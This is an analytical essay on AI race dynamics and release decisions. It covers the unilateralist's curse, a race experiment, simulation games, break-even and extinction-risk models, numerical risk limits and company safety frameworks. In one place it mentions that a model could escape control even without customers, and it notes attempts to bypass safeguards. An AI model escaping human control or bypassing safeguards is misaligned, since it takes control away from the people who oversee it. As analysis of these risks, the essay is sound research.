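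Less enmity lowers the risk in every row. Adding teams raises the risk in every row in this case, though it can reduce the risk when information is private and µ is higher. Public information is also slightly safer than private information when enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest that teams share what they know about their capabilities in some low-enmity races and keep it secret in others, but they warn that secrecy makes it harder to build trust.

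This does not make ignorance a sensible policy for governments. Even uninformed teams in the model know the true range of possible capabilities. American officials in the late 1950s did not, and many greatly overestimated the Soviet missile force, so better intelligence removed a reason for alarm. The model also cannot show the value of checking whether a rival has kept a promise, because its teams cannot make agreements. An inspection that confirmed safety testing without revealing how advanced the system was might avoid much of the danger.

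### When the most optimistic developer decides

A dangerous release can happen even if developers are not competing. Suppose ten developers have similar models, releasing any one of them would do more harm than good, and every developer wants only what is best for the world. Each studies the question independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly judging release safe. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them releases.

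Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, give this problem its name. If N developers each have a probability p of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts on it is:

1 − (1 − p)^N

With twenty developers and the same 5% chance for each, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 64%. This can happen even if nobody is selfish or biased. In the model, each person is as likely to underrate a project as to overrate it, but the person who rates it most favourably decides whether it happens. In the mid-nineteenth century, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner, Thomas Austin, who thought the idea harmless. He imported a dozen or two in 1859, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

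The 40% figure applies if the developers' mistakes are independent. If all ten relied on the same safety test, they would tend to be right or wrong together. The chance that at least one would release would then fall towards 5%, but a flaw in the test could lead all ten to release at once.

The curse becomes worse when developers also worry about one another. The executive in the worked example should release immediately if she thinks there is more than about a 47% chance that someone else will release an equally dangerous model within three months. Suppose each of her rivals has a 5% chance of doing so. With twelve rivals, the chance that at least one releases is 46%, so she waits, but a thirteenth rival raises it to 49%, so she releases. The combined chance that a rival releases by mistake gives her a sound reason to go ahead, even though each one is very likely to hold back.

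Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's tendency to act too often. They can share their evidence and reasoning before deciding, although this may not settle the disagreement. They can also demand stronger evidence before acting. To cut the group's chance of a mistaken release from 40% to 5%, each of the ten developers would have to cut its own chance of error from 5% to about 0.5%.

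A vote would reduce the danger much further. If at least six of the ten developers had to judge a release safe, the chance of a mistaken release would be about 3 in a million, as long as their errors were independent. Scientists have managed something similar by consensus. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They met at Asilomar in February 1975 and agreed on guidelines for resuming the research.

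The same caution can block good decisions. Suppose a release would be safe and valuable, but each of the ten developers has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If anyone may act alone, the chance that at least one releases is 97%. If six must agree, it falls to 5%. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most of the others with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had deferred to them, the public would not have learned from him how badly the war was going. An AI company employee with evidence of a hidden danger could face the same choice.

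Veto power creates the unilateralist's curse in reverse. If ten regulators can each block a beneficial system, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous, the chance that at least one blocks it is about 40%. Giving every worried party a veto would therefore replace a bias towards recklessness with an equally strong bias towards caution.

Who votes also matters. People who think a technology is too dangerous may never develop the means to build it, so a vote among those able to release it can favour optimists. A vote among frontier AI companies would have this problem, because a researcher who thinks that nobody should build such systems is unlikely to run such a company. Bostrom and colleagues consider extending the vote to everyone the decision affects, or to everyone competent to judge it. A vote would not restrain a developer determined to go ahead regardless.

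### An experiment with an artificial race

Most of these results are calculations about idealised players. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how real people behave in such a race. They paired participants recruited online and asked each to play a company competing for technological supremacy. Their main analysis covered 338 people.

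In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and earned a slightly larger immediate payment. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

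A player who made unsafe moves and then won or tied might suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. This risk rose with the share of rounds in which the player chose unsafe development, reaching 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a player who chose it every time. Someone in the 60% group who made unsafe moves in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected a person's attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict unsafe play. But players chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how they played the race.

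The researchers added the 10% group later, after seeing that people were not behaving as their original model predicted. Players in this group chose the unsafe option 64% of the time. This was significantly higher than in the other groups in a simple comparison, but not after adjusting for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

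The rival's last move was a better predictor. In the fullest version of the main analysis, a rival's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 (a coefficient of 0.607). That would raise a 50% chance of an unsafe move to 65%. The figure applies to players who had just played safe. In the type of analysis that the researchers had registered beforehand, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

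The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut a player's odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for the player's first-round move. Among players who had just made an unsafe move, the estimated effect was reversed, so those further ahead were more likely to play unsafe again.

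Many of the unsafe choices could have been sensible. Over a race of average length, two players who always played safe would earn 59 units each. With a maximum risk of 60%, two who always played unsafe would average only 27 each, but someone who always played safe against an unsafe rival would earn about 5. A player who expected the rival to play unsafe therefore had good reason to do the same, much as in Tan's race. With a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the four strategies that Fernández Domingos and Han modelled was to start safe and then copy the rival. Frequent unsafe play in that group is harder to justify, and mistakes may explain some of it.

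The findings about rivals came from exploratory analyses, which researchers choose after seeing the data, so they are more likely to reflect chance patterns. They also do not establish cause, because each player's move depended on what had happened earlier in the race. The participants were ordinary people competing for a £2 prize, and they may behave differently from an executive or president with advisers and months to decide.

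The experiment cannot test the cancellation effect either, because an unsafe winner put only their own earnings at risk, so holding back protected a player from the setback. In a closer test, the setback would wipe out both players' earnings. Researchers could then tell some players that their rival was certain to continue and others that it might stop. If people reason as the models assume, the size of the shared loss should matter only to players whose rival might stop. The test could also help distinguish a sensible attempt to catch up from gambling to avoid a loss, which prospect theory predicts when defeat seems nearly certain.

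### Simulated races with experts

Simulation games have more knowledgeable players and offer a wider range of choices. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments such as the United States and China, or technology companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, competing to develop AI that could transform the world. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, which totaled almost 200 hours.

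Companies in these games typically stressed safety when talking to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Several teams often reached transformative AI at about the same time. When one bloc seemed about to win, the losing side often used military force to stop it from deploying its system. Good outcomes almost always required coordination between players who had strong reasons to compete. Agreements to slow down were hard to reach and usually depended on governments stepping in, and deception often weakened them. These patterns fit the models in which restraint is worthwhile only for players who can trust each other.

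TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China to slow it down. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, which has the world's most advanced chip factories.

The moderator's ruling also shows why such games are weak evidence about the real world. Players choose what to do, but the rules and the moderator largely determine what follows. The designers built Intelligence Rising around a race, partly to make people more aware of catastrophic risks, so it cannot show how likely a race is. The lessons also rely on the memories of three facilitators, who may remember dramatic games better than dull ones. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had an independent specialist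 put structured questions to the facilitators, but that does not replace a count of what players did in each game.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a different kind of exercise, run by the research organisation RAND. Participants receive a scenario about an acute crisis for American security or the economy, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads their discussion of what it means. Organisers could turn exercises like this into experiments by changing one fact at a time. They might tell half the groups that the United States was six months ahead of China and the other half that it was six months behind, then record how many in each half recommended cutting safety tests. They could also ask every group how likely China was to hold back, to see whether the groups that chose to race had good reason to expect a race.

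## Calculating whether to release, wait or stop

A developer that has estimated the danger of a system and judged what its rivals will do still has to compare its options. The standard method is decision analysis, in which an analyst lists the options, estimates how likely and how good or bad each outcome is, and checks which uncertain figures could change the answer. The arithmetic is easy, and most mistakes come from what the analyst puts in or leaves out.

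### The options and the people they affect

The worked example compared releasing a model at once with waiting three months. The company could also keep the model to itself permanently, or release it to some customers first. Suppose it gives the model only to vetted customers during the three months of testing. This recovers $1 billion of the $2 billion that waiting costs, and carries a tenth of the danger of a full release. After the general release, society has gained $9 billion against an expected loss of $1.75 billion, for a net gain of $7.25 billion. That is $500 million more than it would gain if the company released nothing during those months, and the limited release remains better as long as it carries less than a fifth of the danger of a full one.

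*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's policy lists restricting access to vetted users as one of its safeguards against misuse. A limited release helps much less if the main danger is that the model escapes control, which could happen even if it has no customers.

The analyst also has to decide whose losses count. In the worked example, a company that counts only its own losses takes too much risk, but counting only one's own losses can also make a decision-maker too cautious. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025) describes a clinic deciding whether its doctors should use AI to read scans. In the paper's invented but plausible figures, doctors using AI find 80% of cancers instead of 72.5% and raise fewer false alarms. This increases the value of the results to the clinic from 0.18 to 0.40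 on an arbitrary scale.

The clinic may still reject the AI, because it will take the blame when the AI leads a doctor to miss a cancer she would otherwise have found. Lehner and Yeo assume that reviewers notice 80% of those errors but only 1% of the cancers doctors find thanks to the AI. When the blame and the credit are counted, the clinic's total falls to 0.15, slightly worse than having no AI, although its patients would be better off with the AI.

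Lehner and Yeo see the same pattern in the history of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. In September 2023 a study found that its cars in San Francisco had caused 94% fewer accidents than human drivers doing similar work. About a week later, a car with a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which stopped and then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis about a year later. California also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, which complicates the case, but one accident that a human driver would not have caused clearly mattered more than the cars' overall record.

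### The break-even probability

The break-even probability is the chance of catastrophe at which the expected loss equals the gain. For a choice between releasing the model now and never releasing it, the calculation is:

Break-even probability = gain ÷ loss = $10 billion ÷ $5 trillion = 0.2%

The company's estimate of 0.1% is below this threshold, so releasing is $5 billion better than never releasing. Correcting for a flawed safety argument raises the estimate to 0.345%, which makes releasing $7.25 billion worse than never releasing.

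The option of waiting adds two more break-even points. If testing always removes three-quarters of the danger, the best choice for society is as follows.

| Chance of disaster if released now | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.053% | Release now |
| 0.053% to 0.64% | Wait three months, then release |
| Above 0.64% | Do not release |

If the danger is 0.1%, releasing is better than never releasing, but waiting is better than both. Two executives who put the danger at 0.1% and 0.6% don't need to resolve their disagreement before deciding, because both should wait.

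The corrected figure of 0.345% also falls in the middle row, but here the assumption about testing matters. Most of that risk comes from the possibility that the safety argument is wrong. If the tests only refine the argument and don't check whether it is wrong, three months of work lowers the risk to about 0.27%. The expected loss is then $13.7 billion, well above the $8 billion gain, so the company should not release even after waiting.

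### Which figures could change the answer

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so a good analysis uses a range for each. A sensitivity analysis then varies one input at a time to see whether the best option changes. The ranges below are illustrative, and the fourth column gives the advantage of waiting over releasing now at each end of the range.

| Input | Original figure | Range | Advantage of waiting | Answer changes at |
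|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0.1% | 0.01% to 1% | −$1.6 billion to $35.5 billion | 0.053% |
| Cost of disaster | $5 trillion | $1 trillion to $20 trillion | −$1.25 billion to $13 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Share of danger that testing removes | 75% | 10% to 90% | −$1.5 billion to $2.5 billion | 40% |
| Cost of waiting | $2 billion | $1 billion to $3 billion | $2.75 billion to $0.75 billion | $3.75 billion |

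The company doesn't need a more precise estimate of the cost of waiting, since no figure in the range changes the choice. It should instead find out how much danger its testing removes, which it may be able to learn from earlier models. The table omits the $10 billion gain because the company collects it either way, minus the cost of waiting if it releases later. The gain matters only in deciding whether to release at all.

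An analyst who has to enter a single figure for the chance of disaster should use the average of the possible values. If 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the average is 0.37%, almost four times the middle value.

### What waiting can teach

Waiting can be worth more than releasing at once, even if it makes the model no safer. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the model is harmless and a 10% chance that it is dangerous, meaning it has a 1% chance of causing the disaster. The overall chance of disaster is still 0.1%, so releasing at once is still worth $5 billion. If three months of tests would show for certain which kind of model it is, the company could release a harmless one for a gain of $8 billion and scrap a dangerous one. Waiting would then be worth $7.2 billion on average, $2.2 billion more than releasing at once.

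If the tests never fail a harmless model, they are worth the wait as long as they catch at least about 48% of dangerous ones. If they catch none, the company has spent $2 billion and learned nothing. The tests are just as useless if the company would release the model whatever the results. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues more generally that the value of safety tests depends on whether the people in charge will let the results change the decision.

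Information is most valuable before an irreversible step. If the company could withdraw its model at the first sign of trouble, before any serious harm, it could release it immediately and learn from its use. But it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) mentions a result by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman that delaying adoption of a transformative technology can be best if some of its harms can't be undone.

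Waiting usually keeps the option of release open, but a rival may take the market in the meantime, or a temporary ban may become permanent. Bostrom suggests that a ban could become permanent without anyone intending it, because each time the launch date arrived, the people in charge would feel the immediate danger more strongly than the distant benefit and put the launch off again.

### The lives that delay costs

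About 170,000 people die every day, or 15.5 million in three months. Delaying a single model causes only the deaths that the model would have prevented, but even a tiny share of the total could change the decision. Jones cites a value of around $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old American. At that value, the $5 trillion disaster is equivalent to 500,000 deaths. Waiting prevents the equivalent of 375 deaths on average, and its $2 billion cost is equivalent to 200. If the delay also caused more than 175 deaths not counted in the $2 billion, or roughly one in every 90,000 deaths over the three months, the company should release at once.

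Whether a three-month delay would cause that many deaths depends on what is slowing medical progress. If medicine lacks new ideas for drugs, every later cure may arrive three months late, but an earlier model would make less difference if clinical trials are the slow part. Bostrom himself expects systems just short of artificial general intelligence to lower death rates slowly, because treatments need long trials and then more time to spread around the world.

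These deaths are easy to overlook, but it is also a mistake to credit one model with everything AI will do for medicine. Researchers waiting for that model can still use the previous one or a competitor's.

### When the loss is human extinction

Dollar figures stop making sense if the disaster would kill everyone. Jones, an economist at Stanford, compares extinction with economic growth by asking how much each would change people's wellbeing. In his simplest model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a fixed chance of extinction for every year of use. Society should keep using it as long as:

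chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate

Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about 6 years of consumption, dividing $250,000 for a year of life by $40,000 of yearly consumption. If the chance of extinction is 2% a year, the left side is 12% and society should not use the AI at all. If the chance is 1%, the left side is 6% and society should start. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes more valuable, and society should stop using the AI when a year is worth 10 years of consumption.

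How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, γ, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people who already have plenty. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit, but when γ is 2 or more, wellbeing approaches a ceiling. For an extinction risk of 1% a year, Jones finds very different answers in these two cases.

| Curvature (γ) | Years of use | Final consumption | Total chance of extinction |
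|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

The gap arises because wellbeing has an upper limit when γ is 2. It is 6 units today and could never exceed 7, even with infinite wealth. Risking 6 units to gain at most 1 makes sense only if the chance of losing them is small.

In a second model, society takes a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. The world without AI still grows by 2% a year. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

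| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

When γ is 2 or 3, longer lives affect the acceptable risk more than infinite consumption does. The benefit of more consumption is capped, whereas extra years of life can be weighed directly against the risk of losing years. When Jones discounts the future much less, the highest acceptable risk for infinite consumption with γ at 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI doesn't lengthen lives, but rises from 30% to 91% if it does.

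Jones says his figures for yearly danger are made up, and he doesn't offer the model as a verdict on AI. He finds the willingness to take almost any risk for infinite consumption unappealing, and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1. His model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Many people think extinction is worse, because nobody would be left to rebuild or have children. He also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

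Jones also assumes that a single planner decides for everyone. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races*, a draft thesis (Currie, 2026), adds a second team that wants to win the race. In one case, γ is 1, the loser consumes 30% less than the winner, and the leading team has half the head start it would need to ignore its rival. The leader then uses so much AI that humanity's chance of survival falls to 25%, compared with 67% under Jones's planner. Currie also summarises a later paper by Jones, which finds that spending around 2% of national income to reduce an extinction risk of about 1% would be reasonable.

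### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom, a philosopher long known for his warnings about extinction, asks a narrower question: when should the world launch superintelligence if only the people alive today count? He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when:

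(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any danger below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%.

In the more useful part of his analysis, Bostrom considers delaying the launch while safety research reduces the danger. Suppose the danger is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year removes about two percentage points of danger. But about 2.5% of people die in that year, and an immediate launch would have had an 80% chance of saving them, so waiting also loses about two percentage points of expected survival. Because the gain and loss nearly balance, the best delay is only eight months. If the danger starts at 50%, the best delay is 9.4 years, by which time the danger has fallen to about 19%.

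These results from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give the best delay when a year of life counts equally no matter when it is lived.

| Yearly fall in the danger | Danger of 5% at the start | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
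| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

In the top row, where safety doesn't improve, waiting has no value. The row's result depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice at a danger of 50% with no safety progress is never to launch.

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore favours reaching that point quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one version of his model, he adds safety tests whose results can change the launch date. The tests help in every scenario he tries, sometimes by delaying a dangerous launch and sometimes by allowing an earlier launch. In one scenario they bring the average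 launch date forward by about two years, although the average danger at launch rises slightly.

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom leaves out everyone who has not yet been born. Extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, and many people alive today care about that. Haggstrom also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance to live for 1,000 years. He argues that nobody should take such a risk without the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. One reader of the forum version added that, by Bostrom's reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality.

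Bostrom replied to readers that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as the whole of ethics, but thinks it is one part of a reasonable view and worth studying separately. Another reader defended the approach as closer to how people behave, since most spend far more on living relatives than on the distant future. That spending is some evidence about priorities, but a person can save little for her great-grandchildren and still strongly object to a gamble that would prevent them from existing.

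The objection about consent is harder to answer with a better model. An old or sick person has more to gain from an early launch than a healthy child does, and an average hides that difference. Bostrom's results are more persuasive as a warning that delay harms people than as a guide to how much danger to accept. They also have little bearing on the release of an ordinary AI model, which might bring medical advances forward by weeks but won't by itself let anyone live for centuries.

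The person deciding may also have a personal stake in the timing. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds that risks of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish people who want to survive should accept even higher risks. An ageing chief executive who wants to live to see the benefits could therefore rush deployment without misjudging the odds.

### Expected value, risk limits and precaution

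Expected value is not the only defensible rule. It requires a probability for every outcome, and under deep uncertainty nobody can give a credible one. Suppose the company can say only that the danger of an immediate release lies somewhere between 0.001% and 1%. The net value to society at each end is:

| | Danger of 0.001% | Danger of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | $9.95 billion | −$40 billion |
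| Wait three months | $7.99 billion | −$4.5 billion |
| Never release | $0 | $0 |

Maximin, a very cautious rule, is to choose the option with the best worst case, which is never to release. Minimax regret, a milder rule, is to choose the option with the smallest worst-case loss to society compared with the best available choice. Never releasing could cost society $9.95 billion compared with an immediate release, while waiting could cost it at most $4.5 billion compared with never releasing, so under this rule the company should wait. Neither rule needs a single probability, but both depend entirely on the ends of the range. If the highest plausible danger were 2%, the choice under minimax regret would also be never to release. And if patients died because the company refused to release, the bottom row would no longer be zero, and even maximin might lead to release.

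Other industries often set a maximum tolerable risk. American nuclear regulators use benchmarks of a 1 in 10,000 chance per reactor per year of serious damage to the core, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a large early release of radioactivity. Aviation regulators require that each system failure that would destroy an airliner have a chance of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They based this figure on past accident rates. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of those, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators divided that rate among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures.

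If the company had to meet the nuclear benchmark for a large release, it could not release its model even after three months of testing, because a danger of 1 in 4,000 would still be 25 times the limit. It would have to keep testing or give up $6.75 billion in expected value. That may be justified to protect people who never agreed to the risk, but a limit on danger alone does not reflect how much good the model would do.

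Whether a limit applies to each person's risk or to the chance of the whole disaster matters as much as the number chosen. Britain's safety regulator treats a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year as the most that an industry should normally impose on a member of the public, and expects companies to reduce smaller risks where the cost is reasonable. A 1 in 1,000 chance of 500,000 deaths, spread over 8 billion people, gives each person about a 1 in 16 million chance of dying. The model in the worked example would easily pass this test, because a limit on each person's risk doesn't account for all the deaths coming at once. For human extinction, each person's risk equals the chance of the disaster, and the British limit is far stricter than Jones's model. With γ at 2 and 3, 10% growth and no increase in lifespan, his highest acceptable risks are 200 to 500 times the British limit, although his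 is a single risk and the British limit applies every year.

Aviation and nuclear regulators can also check their limits against long records of accidents and failed parts. AI developers have no comparable record of catastrophes, so a limit of one in a billion would be almost meaningless for them because nobody could show that a new model met it.

### Proposals for numerical limits on AI risk

Several groups have nonetheless proposed numerical limits for frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) draws on other industries to explain how a company could use such a limit, either to decide directly whether to release a model or to guide its other rules. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) recommends stating the limit as a probability and a severity over a period of time, such as a maximum chance per year of a given amount of damage. Without the period, a developer could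 make many releases that each stay within the limit but together far exceed it. Where the harm is hard to price, a developer could instead set a maximum probability for a harmful event that it describes in words. It would then work out how strong its safeguards must be at each level of dangerous ability to stay within the limit.

In practice, developers have mostly set limits on capabilities. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that capability limits have become the most common type of limit for biological risks. Such a limit might apply when a model can give meaningful help to someone building a biological weapon. Developers can test for that more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. But the limit still implies a judgment about how much danger is acceptable, and nobody outside the company can see that judgment.

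Stelling and colleagues examined the safety policies of 12 AI companies and found that none stated what probability of a given harm it would accept. Some companies did define the harm in numbers. xAI defined it as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure, and OpenAI as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But without a stated probability, readers can't tell whether a company would accept a 1 in 100 chance of such harm or only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. None of the companies explained how it had decided what was tolerable or set a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as the maximum share of attempts to bypass them that may succeed.

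That assessment dates from December 2025 and covers what companies wrote, so a company could be using a number in private. Later reviews suggest that little has changed in public. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) urged Anthropic to replace its qualitative limits with numerical ones tied to risk. In September, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) described the industry's limits as still largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and said phrases like "meaningful uplift" are too vague to enforce consistently.

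California requires large developers to publish their safety policies, and the European Union's code of practice asks signatories to set criteria for acceptable risk, but neither sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) says that deciding which trade-offs between risk and benefit to accept requires public debate. This is a good reason for a company not to choose that maximum alone, but without a public limit, each company's choices still determine how much risk everyone else bears.

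The main argument for publishing a numerical risk limit is that outsiders could see when a company weakened its standards. A company that raised its limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 would have to defend the change. The main objection is that risk estimates are too poor to compare with any limit, and that staff under pressure would produce an estimate just below it. A limit could still be useful if the company had to publish its risk calculation and let outsiders challenge it.

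### How a biased analyst can bend the result

An analyst can distort the calculation by leaving out an option. If the analyst compares release only with never releasing, a 0.1% danger seems worth taking, even though waiting would be better. Comparing release only with a perfectly managed pause makes waiting look better than it is. Bostrom lists ways a real pause could go wrong, including secret military projects and a sudden leap in AI when the pause ends.

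The choice of baseline can also bias the calculation. Stelling and colleagues found that both OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies allowed arguments from marginal risk, which count only the danger a model adds to what already exists. Suppose a rival's model already poses a 0.08% danger. An analyst can then say that a new model with a 0.1% danger adds only 0.02 percentage points, which is below the 0.053% at which waiting becomes worthwhile. This is correct if the new model does add that little. But if ten companies in turn each release a model 0.02 percentage points more dangerous than the last, the danger rises by 0.2 percentage points, even though each increase is below the threshold.

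Experts can also bias the estimates unintentionally. Lehner and Yeo expect doctors to overestimate how often they would have been right without AI. After the AI makes an error, hindsight makes them even more confident that they would have avoided it. Both biases lead doctors to overestimate the harm AI does and underestimate the errors it prevents, so a clinic that relied on their estimates would be too cautious about using it. At an AI company, overconfidence in the safeguards would lead to too little caution.

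Estimates of the value of waiting are especially easy to skew, because nobody knows what a test will show until someone runs it. An analyst who wants to release can say that more testing would teach the company nothing, while one who wants to stop can say before every round of tests that it will settle the question.

Small changes to the estimates can reverse the decision. In the worked example, waiting saves society $3.75 billion in expected losses and costs $2 billion. If an analyst lowers the chance of disaster, its cost and the share of danger that testing removes by 20% each, the saving falls to $1.92 billion, and releasing at once looks better. If the true chance of disaster were 0.04%, the saving would be $1.5 billion and the company ought to release. Raising the same three figures by 20% each would then lift the saving to $2.59 billion, and the company would wait. A colleague who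 checked any one of these figures could easily take the change for an honest difference of opinion.

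## Setting limits in advance and keeping to them

A company can guard against biased estimates by setting a release limit, a condition under which it may not release a system or develop it further. The company chooses the limit before it knows which model will reach it, how much that model will cost or what rivals will have announced by then.

Money already spent on a project can distort later decisions about it, an error known as the sunk cost effect. In 1985 the psychologists Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine that their company had put $10 million into a plane that radar couldn't detect. With the project 90% complete, another firm began selling a faster, more economical one. 85% of people said they would spend the rest of the money to finish the plane. When others considered a similar project with no earlier investment, only 17% said they would fund it. In a 1976 experiment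 by Barry Staw, business students gave more money to a failing division if they had chosen to fund it earlier than if someone else had. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, and it is a reason to have someone other than a project's sponsor decide whether the project should stop.

Suppose the company in the worked example spent $4 billion on training its model. That money is gone whether or not it releases the model. If the executive treats it as a loss she can avoid by releasing, she weighs the danger against $14 billion instead of $10 billion, and her break-even probability rises from 0.2% to 0.28%. She would then prefer releasing a model with a 0.25% danger to scrapping it, although releasing it has an expected loss of $12.5 billion and a gain of only $10 billion.

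An announced launch date has a similar effect, because delay starts to feel like a loss. Sunk costs can also make people too cautious. An official who has spent two years campaigning for a ban may keep defending it after the evidence for it has weakened.

### The case for and against binding oneself

A fixed limit protects the executive from her later judgment, but it also stops her from using what she learns afterward. Suppose she sets the limit at 0.2%, and researchers then discover that the disaster would cost only $2.5 trillion. The right limit is now 0.4%. If she keeps the old one, she will block a model with a 0.3% chance of causing the disaster, giving up $10 billion to avoid an expected loss of $7.5 billion. That mistake costs society $2.5 billion, the same as the sunk cost mistake. With these figures, she should bind herself if she is more likely to be misled by pressure than to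 learn of a real discovery that makes the limit wrong.

A company that promises to hold back a dangerous model may want an exception for cases where a rival releases an equally dangerous one, because waiting would then achieve little. But a promise with this exception is only as good as the company's judgment of its rivals. A binding promise also gives rivals who would hold back if others did a reason to expect restraint, which private good intentions do not.

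### How a company framework works

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety frameworks. Most of the frameworks begin with a capability that could lead to severe harm, then describe how to test for it and what protection it requires.

OpenAI tracks a capability only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, and the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to undo. In biology, for example, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat. It reaches "Critical" if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat.

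Before release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, since attackers may find ways round refusals. A score above a level chosen in advance suggests that the model may have reached the limit, and experts can then investigate. OpenAI treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out.

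Staff then list the ways the model could cause severe harm, match each with safeguards, and assess the danger that remains. The chief executive or someone he appoints makes the final decision, and the Safety Advisory Group can't block it by refusing to take part.

A framework can therefore fail because the tests miss the capability, the safeguards are weak, or the person in charge accepts too much risk. Setting an early limit on a capability also does little good if nobody has decided what would make it safe to exceed it.

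### What would stop each company

The three leading American developers differ most in what they have promised to do about competitors. The table compares OpenAI's framework, Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a halt | A model that can automate AI research, if Anthropic has a clear lead and no strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | A Critical model, until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Release waits until the remaining risk is acceptable; further development depends mainly on adequate security |
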